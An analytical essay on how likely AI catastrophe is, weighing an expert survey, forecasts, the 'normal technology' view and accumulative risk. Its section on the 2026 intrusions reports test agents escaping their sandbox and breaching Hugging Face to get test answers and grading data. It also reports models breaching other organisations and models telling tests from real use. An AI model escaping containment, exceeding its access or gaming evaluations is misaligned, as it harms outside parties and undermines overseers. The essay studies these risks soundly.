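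The experts considered 24 risks from AI. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", nobody adds new precautions specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

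These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics, or a race between developers | 16.6% | 7% |
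| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

The 18 figures do not imply that a catastrophe is nearly certain. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. But Saeri and colleagues did not estimate this probability, and they expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated. Some categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

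The percentages are averages, so a few very high answers can raise them. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the average is 10%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are. They also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that subject experts are often worse calibrated than people with a record of accurate forecasts.

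Asking experts to divide 100 points among five levels may also have raised the lowest estimates. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) that people tend to spread probability too evenly over whatever categories a questionnaire lists. An even spread here would give each level 20%. An expert who believed a catastrophe had a 2% chance, but moved a fifth of the way towards an even spread, would report 5.6%. This could help explain why the estimates for all 24 risks were 5% or more, though nobody has tested it on this survey.

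### A million deaths or $100 billion

MIT FutureTech lists ten criteria for the survey's top severity level, including a million deaths, $100 billion in financial loss, the collapse of infrastructure across a continent, and a total surveillance state. Meeting any one of them is enough, so nobody can tell how much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about mass death.

The financial criterion is much easier to meet than the one for deaths, since $100 billion corresponds to only about 7,000 deaths at the American value of a statistical life. The question also didn't require the loss to come from one event. According to Saeri and colleagues, some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. If an expert added up the losses from fraud or cybercrime, $20 billion a year would reach the top level in five years.

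The same reading would class cars as catastrophic. The World Health Organization estimates that road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year, so cars would almost certainly reach the highest level in any five-year period. Calling cars catastrophic may be reasonable, but most people imagine something else when they hear that AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe.

The invented cases rank oddly on this scale. Crash, with three deaths, and Release, with 60, are both "substantial", the middle level. Lockout, the five-day bank outage, would be "severe", one level higher, if its whole estimated cost of $110 million counted as financial loss.

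Earlier forecasts with a much higher threshold gave far lower probabilities. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of the chance that a catastrophe kills 800 million people by 2030. AI experts put it at 0.35%, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, put it at 0.01%.

The two sets of estimates may be compatible. If the probability of an AI disaster is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, a 21.5% chance of a million deaths implies about a 0.03% chance of 800 million, which is within the tournament's range. However, nobody knows how quickly the probability of AI disasters falls as they get larger. The tournament took place before ChatGPT was released, and its participants might answer differently now.

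Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. They cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. Their own death threshold is one million, a thousand times higher, so the agreement does little to support a high probability of that many deaths.

### The survey and the British risk limit

Saeri and colleagues argue that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. We can test this roughly against the British limit for industrial sites, if we extend its line to a million deaths:

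- Yearly chance equivalent to 10% over five years: 1 − 0.9^(1/5) ≈ 2.1%
- Extended limit for a million deaths: 0.01 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 in 100 million a year

The survey's 10% is about two million times the limit. If we treat the catastrophe as a $100 billion loss equivalent to 7,000 deaths, the limit becomes about 1 in 700,000 a year, and 10% over five years is still around 15,000 times the limit. AI therefore fails this test despite the problems with the financial threshold.

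But the test is almost impossible to pass. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths is roughly a million times the extended limit when that chance is spread over about eight years. Natural pandemics like the 1918 flu would also fail the test.

A million deaths is also 20,000 times the figure in the original limit, which covers a single industrial site rather than a worldwide technology. The survey measures what experts believe, not how often equipment fails. The comparison can illustrate how large a 10% chance is, but it can't show whether AI is more dangerous than other global hazards.

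### Probabilities without a track record

Several prominent people have given their own figures for disaster from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which favours halting the most advanced research, collects some of them:

- Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20%.
- Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization".
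- In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperforms humans at every task.

These figures describe different events, and the last depends on a condition that may never be met, so averaging them would make no sense. They still show that concern about catastrophe is common among people who know the technology well, although knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at predicting its effects on society.

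Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe deserve little weight. They say a probability can be soundly based on records of similar events, as in car insurance, or on an exact model, as in poker. Forecasters of AI catastrophes have neither, so they rely on personal judgment, and their estimates can differ by orders of magnitude.

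They also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

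But the asteroid also shows why a speculative risk can deserve urgent attention. Astronomers kept measuring even though the 2% risk might turn out to be zero. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to fund more research and monitor how AI fails.

Avoiding probabilities altogether is also hard. An official who spends nothing on preventing an AI disaster is acting as if its probability were too low to justify the money. Even the superforecasters' 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. Someone could reject that number as baseless, but would then need another reason to set the risk aside. The second premise requires only enough evidence that the probability isn't negligible, rather than an exact figure.

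The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped write, gives some support to both sides. It concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Models had also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes it harder to rule out dangerous abilities. The experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was.

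### Whether AI makes the difference

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor do not dispute that terrorists could use AI to help make a biological weapon, but they argue that this does not make bioterrorism an AI risk "any more than it is an internet risk". Information about such weapons is already online, and measures such as controls on dangerous materials work whether or not an attacker uses AI.

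That is a good reason to strengthen those controls, but it does not refute the third premise. A new technology can make an old hazard, such as bioterrorism, much more likely. Suppose the yearly chance of a successful attack is 1 in 10,000 without AI and 1 in 1,000 with it. AI would then account for nine-tenths of the risk. If AI raised the chance only to 1.1 in 10,000, its share would be about a tenth. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on how much more AI helps an attacker than a search engine or a textbook does.

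AI also helps defenders. Suppose it adds 2 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a deadly pandemic by helping attackers, but subtracts 3 in 1,000 by helping scientists detect outbreaks and develop vaccines. Deadly pandemics would then be less likely with AI than without it. The added risk would still matter, because governments might be able to make attacks harder without giving up the vaccines.

The premise is weaker for a single AI model than for AI as a whole. Kapoor and Narayanan say that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. If so, withholding one model would usually only delay an attacker. But a delay of a few months may be enough to fix a dangerous flaw, and a developer who advances the whole field makes new capabilities available to everyone sooner.

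### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps.) OpenAI wanted to measure its models' hacking ability, so it had reduced the safeguards that normally make them refuse dangerous cyber requests. According to Kumari, in *Decoded*, the models used an unknown software flaw to escape their restricted environment, then turned to Hugging Face to try to get the test answers.

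The intrusion lasted roughly five days. Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach* reports about 17,600 reconstructed actions. The agents collected passwords and other credentials and moved between groups of servers. They reached some internal datasets, but the only customer content they accessed was solutions to hacking challenges in five datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or software.

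Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. A malicious software package made by one of the models ran on 15 systems.

Nobody reported a death or injury, so the grades depend on cost. Suppose that Hugging Face spent $2 million investigating and repairing the damage:

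| Scale | Grade for a $2 million loss |
|---|---|
| American military standard | Critical, the second of four levels |
| UK risk register, by cost | Minor, the lowest of five levels |
| The 2025–26 expert survey | Substantial, the middle of five levels |
| Apollo Research's scale for loss of control | Deviation, the lowest of three categories |
| California's SB 53 | One five-hundredth of the threshold for property damage |

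By the harm done, none of these scales would call the intrusion catastrophic.

The answer is less certain if the incident is judged by the harm it could have caused. If the agents had used Hugging Face's systems to spread malicious code to the many developers who download from it, the damage could perhaps have matched the CrowdStrike outage, which cost billions of dollars. That might meet California's $1 billion threshold but not the survey's $100 billion threshold, and a million deaths would require a far worse chain of failures. The agents were apparently looking for test answers and information about how OpenAI was grading them, and there is no evidence that they tried to spread malicious code from Hugging Face.

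A near miss like this is evidence about the steps that happened. A catastrophe might require four steps: agents escape from a test, break into a company, spread malicious code and disable essential services. If each step has a 1 in 10 chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all four is 1 in 10,000. Once the first two have happened, the chance that the incident ends in catastrophe is 1 in 100. The intrusion also suggests that the first two steps are more likely than many people thought. It is much weaker evidence about the last two, especially if they require an aim that the agents did not have.

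People can also learn the wrong lesson from a near miss because nothing terrible happened. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) that people who knew about near misses were more willing to make a risky choice than people who did not. Before the *Challenger* accident, NASA had seen hot gas damage the seals on earlier shuttle flights. This should have made managers more worried, but they grew more confident because the shuttles landed safely.

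Some observers, however, think people overreacted to the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", and Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, reports that many people saw this as an attempt to shift blame from its staff to its AI. The journalist Eoin Higgins goes further in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), arguing that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly and that commentators accepted the industry's story about how powerful the agents were.

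Poor restrictions make the agents' escape less impressive, but the intrusion was still harmful. Whatever we call their behaviour, the agents found an unknown flaw and obtained another company's credentials. Companies' careless mistakes also contribute to the probability of a disaster. Chernobyl happened partly because operators ran a badly planned test, and it still counts as a nuclear accident.

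### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's broader reason for doubting catastrophe is that they expect AI to spread through society slowly, as electricity did, with people and institutions remaining in control. A system would have to work reliably in less important tasks before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. One that took instructions too literally, for example by stealing paperclips when asked to get them quickly, would fail early and be redesigned.

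AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that developers are so careful. It cites a chatbot on a very influential website that, after an untested update, called itself "MechaHitler" and produced offensive posts for hours. This shows that a company can release a badly tested system to a huge audience. It is weaker evidence about hospitals or power stations, because Narayanan and Kapoor's claim was about highly consequential tasks, many of which have strict regulators.

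The 2026 intrusions are a more serious problem for their argument, which relies on dangerous behaviour appearing during tests, when little is at stake. The agents' dangerous behaviour did appear during tests, but those tests harmed outside companies. Early testing therefore protects the public only if the developer can contain the system it is testing.

In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor addressed the intrusions in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They agree with security experts that OpenAI took inadequate precautions, and argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. But they say old security methods are not enough, and that people will be able to control agents as they become more capable only with adequate investment. They want more research, better tools, changes inside AI companies,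 and laws that make companies liable for what their agents do.

Kapoor and Narayanan remain cautiously optimistic. In 2025 they described deception by AI as "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". In their newer essay they still treat control as achievable, but they put more emphasis on the possibility that organisations might not do the necessary work. Much of their remaining disagreement with people who fear catastrophe is about whether companies and governments will act in time. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that the American government's efforts to make society more resilient had been "underwhelming".

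Kapoor and Narayanan made that criticism in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies can release. They consider an intervention extraordinary if it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification needs to be.

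Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative to restricting access to AI models is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. For example, hospitals and power companies could use AI to find their own security flaws, and DNA suppliers could screen orders for dangerous sequences. These measures would help whatever tools attackers use, but they take time, and attackers can use a new model the day it comes out. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, so the two approaches can work together.

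Someone can therefore accept all three premises and still oppose a ban or a licensing system. The argument establishes that AI risk is catastrophic by some threshold, but not which policy would reduce that risk most without unacceptable losses of freedom or of AI's benefits.

### When smaller harms add up

Most arguments about AI catastrophe are about a single enormous event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative one. On the accumulative view, smaller disruptions slowly weaken economies, governments and trust between people, until an event that a stronger society would have survived causes a permanent collapse.

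She describes the process in four stages:

- Something goes wrong in one place, such as a fault in a widely used AI model.
- The effects spread to connected systems.
- Feedback makes them worse.
- The whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly.

Her main illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. People who no longer trust the news, for example, are less likely to believe official advice during an attack on the power grid.

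A similar model exists for other global crises. In *Global polycrisis* (2024), Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues use the word "polycrisis" for crises in several global systems that become entangled and significantly worsen humanity's prospects. They distinguish slow stresses, such as household debt, from sudden triggers, such as a bank failure. Crises can become entangled because several systems share a stress, because one crisis sets off another, or because two crises keep reinforcing each other.

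Lost access to money could be part of such a process. Imagine a household with $600 in savings that loses $100 in each bank outage, through late fees and missed work, and can save $25 a month:

- With an outage every six months, it recovers completely each time.
- With an outage every two months, it loses $50 more than it replaces. The eleventh outage, 20 months after the first, takes the last of its savings.

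In the second case, the household runs out of money because the outages come faster than it can recover, even though no single outage is worse. If millions of households were in that position, the next outage could leave many unable to buy food, and a government that people no longer trusted might struggle to keep order. Many Lockouts could turn into a disaster in this way, although bank outages would have to be far more frequent than they are now. The experts in the Delphi survey rated finance among the sectors most vulnerable to AI, and supervisors' warnings about AI-enabled attacks give some support to that worry.

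The accumulative view has its own weakness, because societies repair themselves. Banks improve their systems after a failure, voters remove bad governments, and people find new jobs. Ireland managed without most of its banks for six months in 1970. Harms will accumulate only if they arrive faster than people can adapt. Kasirzadeh's scenario describes how this could happen, but she doesn't estimate how likely it is or where the critical thresholds are.

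The third premise is also harder to establish for a gradual collapse. If AI, inequality, war and climate change all contribute, nobody may be able to say how much of the damage would have happened without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, gradual harms such as job losses, surveillance and the decline of the free press are more important than sudden catastrophes, but they consider these harms unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

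Kasirzadeh thinks the accumulative view can bring together people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction. If discrimination, fraud and false information make a later collapse more likely, reducing them also reduces existential risk. This gives the two groups a good reason to cooperate, but they would still disagree about priorities. Someone who fears an uncontrollable AI system within five years will want to fund work on control before work on fairer lending decisions.

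### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much various risks worried them.

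Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about immediate ones. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk, whichever headlines they read.

The large sample makes this good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not crowd out other worries. But people can worry about several risks at once more easily than a government can fund work on all of them. A minister with ten specialists who assigns eight to extinction risks has only two left for fraud and discrimination, even if the public cares about all three. Years of coverage might also affect people differently from headlines read in a single session. To find out whether the distraction happens in politics, researchers would need to track budgets, legislation and the time officials spend on each problem.
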